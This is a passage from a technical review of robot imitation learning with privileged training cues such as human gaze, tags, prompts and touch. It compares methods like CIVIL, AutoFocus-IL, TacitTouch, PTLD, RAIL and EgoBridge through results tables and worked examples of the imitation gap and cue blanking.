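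The policy is a vision-language-action model that divides each image into patches. For every patch, the software computes the share G of the teacher's gaze and the share S of the attention that the network gives it when processing the instruction. The extra loss term is

λ · Σ G · log(G/S), summed over the patches

Suppose the teacher looks equally at the cup and the coffee machine. If the network divides its attention between them 99 to 1, the sum is 1.61. If it gives a quarter to each and the other half to the sugar box, the sum is 0.69. The loss therefore penalizes the network more for neglecting an object the teacher looked at than for attending to an extra one.

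Across 18 real tasks with 100 trials each, success rose from 48.1% to 58.6%. Every task improved, by 3 to 25 percentage points, and putting a cup on a plate improved most. The average gain was 11 points in familiar scenes and 10 points when the researchers moved objects, changed their appearance or added new ones. If gaze mainly prevented causal confusion, one would expect a larger gain in the changed scenes, where misleading correlations no longer hold. The results fit better with a general improvement in finding the relevant objects.

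The researchers also varied the weight λ on six of these tasks. An earlier simulation study, Pani and Yang (2026), in *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, tried the same weights with gaze predicted by a model instead of recorded from people. Both groups of results follow the same pattern:

| Weight λ | Success in simulation, predicted gaze | Success on a real robot, recorded gaze |
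|---|---|---|
| 0 (no gaze) | 82% | 59.5% |
| 0.001 | 90.8% | 73.5% |
| 0.01 | 82.2% | 58% |
| 10 | 41.6% | 38% |

Weak targets helped, but very strong ones cut success by a third or more. The one-feature example suggests why. Spare features let RECON's encoder satisfy both loss terms, but attention shares sum to one, so attention that follows the teacher's gaze can't go anywhere else. People don't look directly at everything they use, so a network forced to copy their gaze may miss the position of its own gripper.

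Neither study tried weights below 0.001 or between 0.01 and 10, so the best value may lie elsewhere. These weights also do not carry over to other losses. Banayeeanzade and colleagues searched for good values separately for Atari and simulated driving, and used 10 for the first and 0.0001 for the second. An engineer has to repeat this search for each new setup, which requires test runs with the robot.

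### Real gaze against substitutes

Pani and colleagues trained on the same six tasks with other targets to test whether any target that concentrates the network's attention would have helped.

| Attention target | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 59.5% |
| Recorded human gaze | 73.5% |
| Gaze predicted by a model | 67.2% |
| Center of the image | 55.5% |
| All patches equally | 49.5% |

The target's location clearly mattered, since the two targets that did not depend on the image's content did worse than no target. Predicted gaze beat the policy trained without a target on all six tasks and provided more than half of the benefit of real gaze, without an eye tracker. For a team that already has demonstrations without gaze recordings, predicted gaze may be the better choice.

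The result for the center target also points to a weakness in GazeAct's data. When the software cannot transfer a gaze point to another camera, it uses the center of the image. In a check of five tasks, the transfer succeeded for 71% of the images from the right wrist camera and 79.4% of those from the left, so more than a fifth of the wrist targets were the image center. This may do little harm, because the grasped object is often near the middle of a wrist camera's view, but the researchers did not measure the effect.

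Predicted gaze can also be wrong for particular scenes. In Pani and Yang's simulation, the success rate for picking up a bowl next to a plate rose from 50% to 100%, but the rate fell from 100% to 91.3% for a bowl on a cookie box and from 80% to 73.3% for a bowl in a drawer.

### Letting a vision-language model choose the objects

Gong, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *AutoFocus-IL*, replace human gaze with a large model that works from images and text. The procedure has four steps:

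1. The model views 25 images from a demonstration, describes the task and lists the objects that might appear.
2. A separate detector finds these objects in every image, and software tracks them over time.
3. Whenever the set of visible objects changes, the model receives the current image and the teacher's action, and selects the objects that matter for that action.
4. Software draws a bell-shaped spot around each selected object, adding fainter spots for its positions in the previous four images.

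The resulting mask g enters the loss differently from a gaze mask in GABRIL. If ψ(o) stands for the outputs of the encoder's last convolutional layer, the extra term is

λ · ‖(1 − g) · ψ(o)²‖

This term penalizes activity outside the marked areas but does not require any inside them. The policy can therefore still learn to ignore an irrelevant object that the model marks, but if the model misses an important object, training suppresses features the policy needs.

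Gong and colleagues used the driving recordings from GABRIL to compare the method with several that use human gaze. The score combines completed routes, safety and efficiency. In half the tests, icons on the images showed the driver's previous action.

| Test | Behavior cloning | Best method with human gaze | AutoFocus-IL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar routes | 47.8 | 55.2 | 62.4 |
| New routes | 12.2 | 28.7 | 30.2 |
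| Familiar routes with icons | 32.8 | 44.3 | 44.7 |
| New routes with icons | 8.8 | 21.9 | 26.8 |

Each score comes from 20 drives, and the standard errors for AutoFocus-IL are between 2.8 and 3.9 points, so the results on new routes without icons and on familiar routes with icons are effectively ties. A tie is still useful because AutoFocus-IL needs no gaze recordings. The comparison also favors human gaze, because it uses the best gaze method in each row, and that method differs from row to row.

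A real robot arm lifted a carrot or pulled a pot in 28 of 40 trials when trained with AutoFocus-IL and in 8 of 40 with behavior cloning. The difference was largest with irrelevant objects in the background, where AutoFocus-IL succeeded in 13 of 20 trials and behavior cloning in 1 of 20.

### Incomplete targets

For these robot tests, Gong and colleagues had to train a second detector for the robot's gripper because the object detector did not recognize it. Otherwise, the mask would have left the gripper out, and training would have discouraged the encoder from representing it.

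Brief omissions from the mask also worsen driving. Without the spots from earlier images, an object disappeared from the mask whenever the detector missed it, and the average driving score fell from 41 to 28.3. Behavior cloning averaged 25.4 on the same four tests, so most of the method's advantage depended on this smoothing over time. Smoothing cannot correct a wrong selection by the vision-language model, which updates its selection only when an object appears or disappears. If the model has left out a pedestrian on the sidewalk, the pedestrian may remain unmarked after stepping into the road.

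Human teachers make similar mistakes. Dai and colleagues warn that a teacher may forget an essential object or mention an irrelevant one, especially in tasks with many parts, and suggest that the robot could remind the teacher during the demonstrations. The effect of forgetting an object depends on the loss. In RECON, the action term can still teach the encoder about an object without a beacon if there are spare features, so the robot may only need more demonstrations to learn the object's role. AutoFocus-IL's loss penalizes every feature of the forgotten object, which works against the action term.

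## Training an encoder without cues to copy one that had them

RECON never includes the beacon's reading in the network's inputs. CIVIL, the method Dai and colleagues tested in the coffee task, lets the network use the teacher's cues at first and then removes them. It trains a guided encoder on images filtered using the teacher's tags and words, then trains a deployment encoder to compute the same features from ordinary camera images. When the robot works alone, it uses only the deployment encoder.

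### Phase one: everything else is black

The software records the position a tag gives as b. The vision model DEVA draws a box around the object a prompt selects, and the software adds a box for any object that overlaps a tag. The software then sets every pixel outside the boxes to zero. The masked image y′ shows the cup and the coffee machine on a black background, without the sugar box.

To inpaint the tags, Dai and colleagues use OpenCV, a standard image-processing library.

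The guided encoder f turns the masked image into explicit features and implicit features. The explicit features have to equal the tag readings, so there are exactly as many of them as there are numbers in a reading. The implicit features have no target of their own. They can encode anything else that helps to reproduce the teacher's actions, such as whether the indicator light on the machine is on. Training adjusts the encoder and the policy together to minimize

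L = −average of [log π(a | x, φ) + log h(b | φ_explicit)], with φ = f(x, y′)

where x is the robot's joint state and a the demonstrated action. This resembles RECON's loss, but h is now the identity function, so the second term compares the explicit features directly with the tag reading. Dai and colleagues chose an invertible h to keep irrelevant information out of these features. Frames in which the camera missed the tag can contribute only to the action term.

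The policy is a small transformer, a network that processes sequences. It receives the joint states and features from the current and several earlier time steps.

### Phase two: the same features from the whole image

After phase one the policy works, but only on masked images, and at deployment nobody tells the robot which objects to leave visible. Dai and colleagues therefore freeze the guided encoder and the policy and train the deployment encoder c on the whole image y:

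L_causal = Σ ‖f(x, y′) − c(x, y)‖²

The deployment encoder can produce the same features from an image that includes the sugar box only if it learns to ignore the box. When the robot works alone, it runs this encoder and the frozen policy on live images and joint angles, without tags, prompts or a segmentation model.

Play data are used only in phase two, and here they include prompts as well as tag readings. If the coffee machine stood in just two places during the demonstrations, play data can teach the deployment encoder to locate it in others. The guided encoder has never trained on those arrangements, so its features may be wrong there. The deployment encoder therefore also trains directly on the tag readings, but it can learn the implicit features only by copying the guided encoder. The policy gets no practice in the new arrangements, so it has to generalize from the positions it trained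 on to find the right movement.

### Simulated tasks

CALVIN is a simulated workbench with a robot arm, three colored blocks, a drawer, a sliding door and a light bulb. Dai and colleagues compared CIVIL with behavior cloning and four other methods on three tasks:

- picking up a red block
- opening the drawer if the light is on, or moving the door if it is off
- stacking the red block on a blue or a pink one, depending on the light

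The training sets ranged from 10 to 120 demonstrations. For each method and size, the researchers trained ten policies and tested each on 100 random scenes.

In the picking demonstrations, the block was always on the left or right side of the table. With 120 demonstrations, CIVIL picked it up from the middle almost every time, while all the other methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. The difference was smaller on the left and right sides, where CIVIL succeeded more than 80% of the time and the others more than 50%.

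The middle of the table was new to the policy but probably not to CIVIL's deployment encoder. The play data were as numerous as the demonstrations, came from randomly arranged scenes, and included the block's exact position. Of the other methods, only BYOL also trained on the play images. It learns features by comparing altered versions of the same image, and it was not given the positions. Some of CIVIL's advantage may therefore come from these additional labeled scenes. Behavior cloning did unexpectedly well on the drawer-and-door task, which used no play data. For that task, the paper reports no significant difference between CIVIL and behavior cloning, but significant differences between CIVIL and the four other methods.

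The simulator also supplied perfect positions and boxes, and no tags appeared in the images, so the simulations did not test inpainting or the effect of segmentation errors.

### Four tasks on a kitchen table

The experiments with a real arm did include tags, speech and inpainting. The demonstrations for each task contained a misleading correlation, which the researchers removed in the tests by placing the other objects at random.

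| Task | Misleading correlation | Demonstrations | Test scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scooping meat or stirring vegetables | Sauce bottle present with meat, tomato can with vegetables | 20 | 40 |
| Pressing a red button | Yellow cup always behind the button | 10 | 9 |
| Picking up a cup | Bowl always in front of the cup | 20 | 16 |
| Pulling a bowl to the center | Eggplant in the bowl, carrot in front of it | 20 | 24 |

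Averaged over three training runs, CIVIL had the highest success rate on every task. Dai and colleagues compared it with FiLM, which needs prompts, and Task-VIOLA, which needs segmentation while the robot works autonomously. Task-VIOLA's success rate was below 15% on every task. They did not run behavior cloning on these tasks, so the results do not show how much the tags and prompts add to ordinary demonstrations.

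### The user study

In the coffee task, each of the ten participants taught for five minutes with tags and prompts and for five minutes without. They averaged about 9 demonstrations with the cues and 11 without, because attaching tags took up part of the time.

The researchers then pooled everyone's recordings and drew seven minutes of data for each method, which came to 13 demonstrations for CIVIL and 15 for behavior cloning. They trained each method three times and tested it in nine scenes, three of which had the coffee machine in a new position. CIVIL succeeded in over 77% of its trials (roughly 21 of 27) and behavior cloning in about 40% (roughly 11 of 27).

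Much of the difference came from failures to pick up the cup. The robot failed to pick it up in 48% of trials after behavior cloning and in 15% after CIVIL, although the cup always started in the same spot. This suggests that CIVIL helped partly by making the robot less sensitive to the clutter, not just by teaching it where the cup was.

Chance in the test scenes is unlikely to explain a gap of ten trials. But each method had only one sample of demonstrations, from a mixture of teachers, so the study does not show how well seven minutes of one person's teaching would work.

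Participants rated the tags and prompts as intuitive and easy to combine with demonstrating. Dai and colleagues had predicted that teaching this way would be as easy as ordinary demonstration, but they tested the ratings against the scale's neutral point rather than against ratings of ordinary demonstration. Eight of the ten participants had interacted with robots before. The software also matched participants' words to a prepared list of objects, changing "black Keurig" to "black coffee maker", and somebody would have to write that list for use in a home.

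### Parts of CIVIL without a test of their own

CIVIL adds tag targets, black backgrounds, inpainting and a second encoder to behavior cloning. The user study compares behavior cloning with all four additions to behavior cloning with none. The paper reports no run that leaves out only inpainting or only phase two, so their separate effects are unknown.

Inpainting could matter a lot, because any smear it leaves is at the position that the explicit features have to encode. The robot performed well, so such smears did not ruin the policy, but they may still have affected it.

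The most useful comparison for phase two would be with a single encoder trained on whole images with both loss terms, much like RECON. If it performed as well as CIVIL, engineers would not need the black backgrounds, the segmentation model or the second round of training.

Phase two also weights every feature error equally, although the frozen policy's actions may depend strongly on one feature and hardly at all on another. Adding a loss on the demonstrated actions would give more weight to the errors that move the arm to the wrong place.

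### Why the demand for data does not grow exponentially

Dai and colleagues support their use of compact features with a theorem. It states that the number of samples N needed to learn a linear policy grows exponentially with the number of features d. This does not follow from their model. Suppose that the features are independent with variance σφ², and that the teacher's actions contain noise with variance σε². If N is much larger than d, each learned weight has an error variance of about σε²/(N·σφ²). The expected squared error of all d weights for one action component is then

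d · σε² / (N · σφ²)

To keep this error constant, N has to grow in proportion to d. Twenty features need twice as many samples as ten.

The exponential claim comes from the entropy of the learned weights, which the paper gives as proportional to

d · ln(σε² / (N · σφ²))

The paper interprets this as an uncertainty that rises linearly with d and falls logarithmically with N. But d multiplies the logarithm, so each additional sample reduces the entropy by more when there are more features, and the entropy reaches zero at the same N for every d. Holding the uncertainty constant would require N to grow as e^d if the formula were d − ln N.

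Using fewer features still reduces the data needed, but only proportionally. The model also assumes that a suitable encoder already exists, so it does not account for the data needed to train one.

### Learning with privileged information

CIVIL belongs to a line of work that began outside robotics. In 2009, Vapnik and Vashist introduced learning using privileged information, meaning information that is available in training but that the finished system will not have. Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues illustrate it with biopsy images in *Unifying distillation and privileged information* (2015). The training images come with an oncologist's written report, but the finished classifier must decide from the image alone whether the tissue is cancerous. They argue against training a network to predict the report and using its prediction as an input, because writing the report is probably harder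 than making the diagnosis.

Distillation had a different purpose. Hinton and colleagues used it in 2015 to train a small, fast network to reproduce the outputs of a large, slow one. Lopez-Paz and colleagues combined the two ideas as generalized distillation:

1. Train a teacher network on the privileged information, here the reports.
2. Use it to compute a probability for each possible answer on every training example.
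3. Train a student on the ordinary inputs, here the images, with the loss (1 − λ) · (error against the correct answer) + λ · (error against the teacher network's probabilities).

The method should help most when data are scarce and the privileged information makes the problem simple. In the best case, the error falls as 1/n with n examples instead of 1/√n so, ignoring constants, 1,000 examples give the same error that would otherwise require a million.

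In these terms, CIVIL's guided encoder is the teacher, the tags and masks are the privileged information, and the deployment encoder is the student. The student copies the teacher's features instead of its answers. The phase-two loss has no term for the correct action, which corresponds to λ = 1.

The same approach has spread to language models. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, review methods in which a model given the solution to a math problem teaches the same model without the solution. They warn that a teacher with too much information can lead the student to memorize shortcuts it cannot use later.

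### Separating the extra information from the copying

A student may improve just because it copies another network, even one with no additional information. CIVIL's experiments cannot distinguish this effect from the benefit of the cues. Yang, Wang and colleagues measured the two separately in *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026). Their method, TacitTouch, trains a teacher network on camera images and touch readings, and a student on camera images only. The student copies the teacher network's outputs and internal features. The table shows average success on four simulated tasks, with about 100 trials per task.

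| Policy | Success |
|---|---|
| Camera only, without distillation | 61.5% |
| Camera-only student of a camera-only teacher network | 66% |
| Camera-only student of a teacher network with touch | 74.5% |
| The same student with an added loss on demonstrated actions | 77.5% |
| Teacher network with touch | 79.5% |

Copying alone added 4.5 percentage points, and the touch information in the teacher network added another 8.5. When the student copied only outputs, not features, success fell from 77.5% to 65%, which supports copying features, as CIVIL does. The loss on demonstrated actions, which CIVIL's phase two lacks, added 3 points. On four real tasks with 20 trials each, the student succeeded 72.5% of the time, compared with 50% for the camera-only policy.

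On some other simulated tasks, however, the student gained almost nothing. In Insert Hole, touch raised the teacher network's success rate from 25% to 85%, but the student stayed at 25%. In Grasp Classify, touch raised it from 48% to 99%, but the student reached only 51%. Yang and colleagues cannot tell whether the camera images lacked the necessary information or the training failed to extract it.

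### PTLD: practice under the student's own control

CIVIL's deployment encoder trains only on recordings from demonstrations and play data, so its training doesn't cover the situations that drift produces. *PTLD* (Chen, Mukadam and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by letting the student collect its own training data.

A robot hand must rotate an object with its fingertips, by touch alone. The researchers first train a policy in simulation by trial and error, with the object's position and orientation among its inputs. Then they attach a printed tag to a real object, track it with four depth cameras, and run the policy on a real hand with 368 touch sensors. A touch encoder learns to compute, from touch and joint readings, the same features that the policy's original encoder computes with the tracked position. At deployment, the touch encoder replaces the original, and the tag and cameras are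 no longer needed. The touch encoder receives no images, so the tag cannot leave a visual trace in its data.

The researchers collect three rounds of 30 two-minute runs, about 180 minutes in total. After the first round, an unfinished version of the touch encoder controls the hand. The cameras still track the tag, so the original encoder can supply the correct features for any situation the student reaches. This is DAgger with the teacher network in place of the human expert.

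Chen and colleagues report a 182% improvement on the rotation task over policies without touch. Their method also outperformed a policy trained the same way with joint readings instead of touch, and a touch policy whose teacher network wasn't given the object's position. The evidence is weaker for turning an object to a series of target orientations. The hand reached an average of 3.3 targets with touch and 2.1 without, but the difference could be due to chance, since there were only ten trials each and the standard deviations were 1.55 and 2.14.

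The method depends on touch revealing how the object lies in the hand. A network given the touch encoder's features estimated changes in the object's orientation with an average error of 0.26 radians (15 degrees), compared with 0.95 radians (54 degrees) from joint readings alone. Other senses can be enough for other tasks. In *VE2VF* (2026), a student network with no camera learned from a teacher network that had one. Using position, motion and force readings, the student succeeded in 95% of trials on contact tasks such as insertion.

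A student can outperform its teacher. Chen and colleagues tracked a cube with software because fingers would often have hidden a tag. The tracking drifted over time, which hurt the teacher's original policy but not the student's touch policy.

This kind of practice would be more awkward for CIVIL. The tags would have to stay on the objects while the deployment encoder controlled the arm, so the software would have to remove them from live images by inpainting. Hidden radio beacons would make the inpainting unnecessary.

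### Two identical cups

A student network cannot copy the parts of its teacher's output that depend on information it cannot get from its own input. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) calls the resulting difference between the two networks the imitation gap.

Suppose two identical cups stand 12 centimeters to the left and right of the robot's midline. Before each demonstration, the teacher tosses a coin, tags one cup and picks it up. The software then inpaints the tag. At the start of every demonstration, the student's image shows the same two cups, and the right answer is −12 half the time and +12 the other half. If the student outputs y, its expected squared error is

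½(y + 12)² + ½(y − 12)² = y² + 144

The error is smallest at y = 0, so the gripper heads for the gap between the cups and closes on nothing. If the teacher tagged the right-hand cup three times out of four, the student would aim 6 centimeters to the right and still miss.

In CIVIL, this averaging would happen in the deployment encoder. The guided encoder's image shows only the tagged cup, so its explicit feature is −12 or +12. The deployment encoder's image shows both cups, and the squared loss drives its feature to zero, the average of the two. A policy that outputs probabilities could otherwise choose one of the cups, but it cannot recover their positions once the encoder has averaged them.

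The training loss could be misleadingly low, because the arm's movement soon reveals which cup the teacher tagged. If a demonstration has 200 time steps and the direction is clear after 20, the mean squared error over all steps is 14.4 instead of 144. During autonomous work, though, the arm moves straight ahead from the start, so its movement never indicates a cup.

Weihs and colleagues prove more generally that, for policies that output probabilities, the best copy averages the teacher network's action probabilities over all the situations that produce a given observation. In the cup example, this copy picks left or right at random, which is fine if either cup is acceptable.

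The average can also be far worse than a strategy nobody demonstrated. One of their examples has four doors. One opens with an unknown code and is worth 1 point. The other three open freely, but one is worth 2 points and the other two are worth -2 each. A teacher network that knows which door is worth 2 points always opens it. The student picks one of the three at random and loses two thirds of a point on average, when it could have earned 1 by finding the code.

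Something similar would happen if the teacher tagged whichever cup was full. A robot could find that cup by lifting both, but a teacher who knows which cup is full never demonstrates this.

*Hindsight Self-Distillation* (2026), in which the teacher network also receives information about the future, divides the difference between the student and teacher networks into three parts: the information about the action that only the teacher's extra input contains, what the student loses by keeping only a summary of its own input, and the student's remaining training error. At the start of the two-cup task, the first part is one bit, and training on the same inputs cannot reduce it.

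### Ways to close the imitation gap

| Remedy | What it needs | Result with the two cups |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction or extra sensor | A person or hardware at deployment | The robot can take the right cup |
| Memory of earlier observations | An earlier observation that shows the missing fact | No help, because no image shows the tag |
| Teacher network restricted to shared information | A reward and many practice runs | The robot can learn to check both cups, if checking reveals the answer |
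| Practice with a reward | A reward and many practice runs by the student | The same |
| Demonstrations that follow a visible rule | A teacher who knows what the robot can observe | The robot takes the cup that fits the rule |

DAgger changes where the student gets its training data but not what the student can observe, so it is not in the table. *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) shows the difference in simulated navigation. In its Corners task, the robot starts in the middle of a grid and has to reach one of four corners, but only the teacher network is given the target corner. In TunnelVision, the teacher network can detect obstacles on all sides, while the student can detect only those ahead. CollectHealth is a three-dimensional navigation task.

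| Method | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 24% | 12% | 28% |
| DAgger | 38% | 15% | 84% |
| Penalty for actions the student cannot copy | 37% | 74% | 49% |
| RAIL | 100% | 100% | 98% |

DAgger helped a lot in CollectHealth but left most of the gap in the other two tasks. When Mammadov and colleagues gave the student the same information as the teacher network, all the older methods performed nearly as well as the teacher, which confirms that missing information was the main cause of the gap.

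RAIL changes the teacher network instead of the student. It trains two encoders, one for each set of inputs, to produce matching features for the same moment and different features for different moments. The policy learns from these shared features, but its reward signal does not update the encoders. In Corners, the features predicted the target corner with 25.4% accuracy, which is about chance. The policy therefore could not head straight for the target and had to learn to search, as the student must. When the reward signal could update the encoders, the features came to contain information about the target, and the student's success rate fell to 28%.

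The penalty in the table comes from *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024). It lowers the teacher network's reward whenever the teacher's actions differ from those a student would take. In the RAIL experiments, the penalty also made the teacher somewhat worse at the tasks.

Weihs and colleagues leave the teacher network unchanged and let the student practice. For each observation, their method estimates how well a student could reproduce the teacher network's action. The student mostly imitates where the match is good and learns mostly from reward elsewhere. Many earlier remedies require a reward during practice, so *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) instead combines demonstrations with prior assumptions about the penalty for exploring.

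These methods suit simulators, where failed attempts do little harm and software can compute the reward. In a kitchen, somebody would have to reset the cups after every attempt and judge the result. Supplying the missing information is often simpler. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, advises giving the student more sensors, or training it to respond robustly without the missing fact. Giving the student memory works if the fact was visible earlier. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) gives its student its past observations and a plan computed from the initial scene, since the robot's arm can later hide the objects.

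A human teacher can often avoid the gap without a new algorithm. If the teacher always tags the nearer cup, the image determines which cup is tagged, so the deployment encoder can learn the rule. If the choice depends on something the robot has to find out first, the teacher can include finding it out in the demonstration, as the Maniformer operators did when they made the robot lean over and look before choosing an arm.

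## Training with and without the cue, or having a machine supply it

CIVIL needs a second encoder because its first one trains only on guided observations. An engineer can instead train a single policy on a mixture of guided and unguided observations, so that it also trains without the cue. The engineer can also keep the cue and have a vision model produce it whenever the robot works alone.

### Blanking the cue at random

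The simplest mixture needs no new recordings. Each time the training software draws a sample, it sets the marker's reading to zero with probability p and leaves the image and the teacher's action unchanged.

In the earlier example with noise, the camera supplies the cup's position with an error variance of 0.25 and the marker supplies it exactly. With weights w₁ on the camera and w₂ on the marker, the average error in training is now

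(1 − p) · [(w₁ + w₂ − 1)² + 0.25 w₁²] + p · [(w₁ − 1)² + 0.25 w₁²]

The first bracket is the error with the marker and the second is the error without it. Since w₂ appears only in the first bracket, its best value is always 1 − w₁. Substituting this and minimizing over w₁ gives

w₁ = p / (p + 0.25)

| Share p without the marker | Weight on camera | Error with the marker | Error without it |
|---|---|---|---|
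| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.286 | 0.020 | 0.531 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.111 | 0.222 |
| 0.9 | 0.783 | 0.153 | 0.200 |
| 1 (never a marker) | 0.8 | none | 0.2 |

Blanking half the readings lowers the error without the marker from 1 to 0.222, close to the best possible value of 0.2. The remaining gap of 0.022 arises because the policy has only one camera weight for both situations, while the best weight is 0 with the marker and 0.8 without it.

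The policy does not have to compromise if it has an extra input, a flag that equals 1 when the marker reading is real and 0 when the software has blanked it. The policy can then rely on the marker when the flag is 1 and give the camera a weight of 0.8 when the flag is 0, so its error without the marker is 0.2 for any p above zero. Without the flag, a reading of zero could mean either that the marker was blanked or that the cup is in the middle of the table. The flag has to switch between sets of weights, which a neural network can do. In a purely linear policy, the flag would only shift every movement by a constant.

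However, discarding the marker readings also gives an error of 0.2. In this example, the guided samples do not improve the policy's use of the camera, because the camera's weight is zero whenever the marker is present. Random removal is therefore most useful when the reading will sometimes be available at deployment, for instance if the owner leaves radio beacons on a few cups. If the marker will never be available, its readings are more useful as training targets for the encoder.

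Randomly removing the cue during training works well for marker readings and language prompts because they are separate inputs. If a printed tag is also visible in the image, the software has to inpaint it in the samples where the reading is removed, or the policy can still find the cup by looking for the tag. A push is harder to remove because it also makes the recorded action wrong.

### Policies that lose a camera

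Random removal of a teacher's marker seems to be untested on robots. The closest measurements are of robots that lose a camera. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act Under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models*, built MAIL-Bench, a simulated kitchen benchmark with 18 tasks and 50 scenes per task. A policy first attempts every scene with all its cameras. The benchmark then repeats each scene the policy solved, but partway through it switches off the wrist camera, the base cameras, or all of the cameras.

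The researchers fine-tuned GR00T N1.5, a vision-language-action model from Nvidia, for 30,000 steps while randomly dropping camera views. The model received all views with 60% probability, no wrist view with 17%, no base views with 17%, and no images at all with 6%. A flag marked each missing camera, and the network's attention excluded that camera's part of the input.

The table shows results when the cameras failed after 30% of the time the policy had originally needed. The first column of numbers gives the success rate with all cameras. The other columns give the share of scenes solved with all cameras that the policy still solved when the cameras failed, averaged over the tasks.

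| Version of GR00T N1.5 | All cameras | Wrist view lost | Base views lost | All views lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45% | 16.5% | 24.7% | 4.8% |
| Fine-tuned with all cameras, predicted views in testing | 53.2% | 29.4% | 31.6% | 7.9% |
| Fine-tuned with missing views | 54% | 41.2% | 40.5% | 15.1% |
| Fine-tuned with missing views, predicted views in testing | 54.4% | 45.7% | 50.4% | 14.7% |

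The second row is a better comparison than the first, because additional training helped even when no views were missing. Practice with missing views added another 7 to 12 percentage points, although the policy in the second row had the advantage of predicted views. This practice also did no harm when all cameras worked. There was no such comparison for π₀.₅, and the full method did not help when the wrist view disappeared early (15.6% against 16.5%).

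A missing camera often takes away information that the other cameras can't supply, such as how the fingers are placed around a handle. Training can't restore that information, so even the best version failed in about half of the scenes or more. Losing a marker on a cup in plain view should be less serious, because the marker only repeats what the camera shows. But a policy in MAIL-Bench receives a flag that identifies the missing camera, while a policy that loses a marker gets no flag, and the pixels change on the object the robot needs. The marker is also missing from the first frame, whereas the cameras in the benchmark fail after the robot has made some progress.

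When the base cameras fail, a video model uses the last images and the robot's actions to predict what those cameras would show. It also predicts the wrist view, which the software can compare with the real one. The policy stops receiving generated images if the two wrist views differ too much, or after 64 control steps (about 3 seconds) in any case. On top of missing-view training, the predictions added about 10 points when the base views failed early, but only 2.4 points to the overall benchmark score.

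### Adding recordings without the cue

Blanking out the cue only approximates an unguided observation, because it leaves in anything else the engineer forgot to remove, such as the shadow of the teacher's arm. The teacher can therefore record a few demonstrations without the cue and add them to the training data.

In the linear example, this has the same effect as blanking the same share of readings. If 2 of 20 demonstrations have no marker, the error without it is still 0.53. A single unguided observation was enough when the camera had no noise, because one set of weights then fitted both situations. With a noisy camera, fitting the 18 guided demonstrations still shifts weight toward the marker, which is more accurate. Counting each unguided demonstration nine times would lower the error to 0.222. With real data, such heavy weighting also makes the policy copy whatever was peculiar to those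 two demonstrations.

A neural network could also treat the marker's presence as a flag and learn two separate skills. It would then learn to act without the marker from only two demonstrations. The teacher should at least use the same range of cup positions with and without the marker, so that the marker's presence does not also predict where the cup is.

The best evidence for mixing comes from a more extreme case, in which some recordings show a person and others a robot. In *DexRoam*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used a headset and a head-mounted camera to record people doing household tasks. Adding these recordings to robot demonstrations raised average success on five real tasks from 29% to 56% with GR00T N1.7 and from 32% to 57% with π₀.₅. Mixed training also matched robot-only training while using half as many robot demonstrations.

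Software first corrected the human motions by mapping them to the robot's body, expressing each movement relative to the current pose, and slowing down the recordings, because people work faster than the robot. Leaving out the relative movements or the slowing made the policy substantially worse. Adding unguided recordings to the guided ones therefore does not make up for wrong action labels.

Corrections can provide unguided observations in the situations where the policy needs them most. The robot works without the cue, and a person takes over with a joystick when it makes a mistake. Wu, Kumar and Berenson (2026), in *Topology-Informed Visual Prompting For Vision Language Action Policies*, automate the corrections in simulation. They run a policy, randomly move the gripper off its path, and have a motion planner compute a way back if the arm ends up on the wrong side of an obstacle. Before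 testing on a real robot, they trained further on 18 short real recordings, which had 3% as many frames as the simulated data. They report no real-robot test without these recordings, so it is unclear how much the recordings helped.

### Matching features without paired frames

Mixed training does not force the encoder to compute the same features from guided and unguided images of the same scene. *EgoBridge* (Punamiya, Patel and colleagues, 2025) found that the features often form separate clusters when a policy trains on human and robot recordings together. CIVIL avoids this by using pairs of images from the same moment, one masked and one complete. Separate demonstrations provide no such pairs, so a loss has to compare the two sets of features as a whole.

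One such loss requires both sets to have the same distribution, but this can remove information that the task needs. Suppose the cup was on the left in 80% of the guided demonstrations and in 20% of the unguided ones. A feature that encodes the cup's side then has a different distribution in each set, so the loss penalizes it. The encoder can reduce this loss to zero by dropping the cup's side from the features.

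Balancing the cup positions helps, but the encoder could still assign the same feature value to "left" in guided images and "right" in unguided ones, and the two distributions would match perfectly. The behavior cloning loss discourages this mistake if the unguided images come with demonstrated actions, but nothing in the training discourages it if somebody only filmed the table.

EgoBridge uses the actions to decide which features should match. For each robot sample j in a training batch, it finds the human sample with the most similar movement. The comparison uses dynamic time warping, which allows one movement to be faster than the other. If D_ij is the squared distance between the features of human sample i and robot sample j, the cost of matching them is

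C_ij = λ · D_ij if i has the movement most similar to j, and D_ij otherwise

with λ much smaller than 1. A method called optimal transport then spreads the weight of every sample over the samples in the other set. It chooses the weights T_ij to keep the total cost Σ T_ij · C_ij low, which favors the discounted pairs. Training reduces this cost together with the behavior cloning loss, so matched samples end up with similar features.

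In one test, a robot had to put a toy in one of 24 drawers and close it. The robot demonstrations covered three quarters of the drawers, and the human recordings covered all of them.

| Training | Drawers in both sets | Drawers only in human recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Robot demonstrations only | 19% | 0% |
| Both sets, no matching | 22% | 0% |
| Both sets, matching features alone | 33% | 17% |
| Both sets, matching features and actions | 47% | 33% |

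Mixing the recordings without matching hardly helped, whereas the gains in DexRoam were large. Matching improved the results, especially when it took the actions into account. However, the six new drawers were tested in only 12 trials, so the last two rows differ by two successes in that column. When Punamiya and colleagues compared movements without allowing for different speeds, success in the familiar drawers fell below the 22% achieved without matching, so poorly chosen pairs can be worse than none.

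They expect this way of pairing to work less well when a policy learns several tasks, because reaching for a cup and reaching for a sugar box, for example, may be nearly the same movement. If inpainting can remove a marker or a hand from the guided images, it provides exact pairs, which should be safer than pairs inferred from movement.

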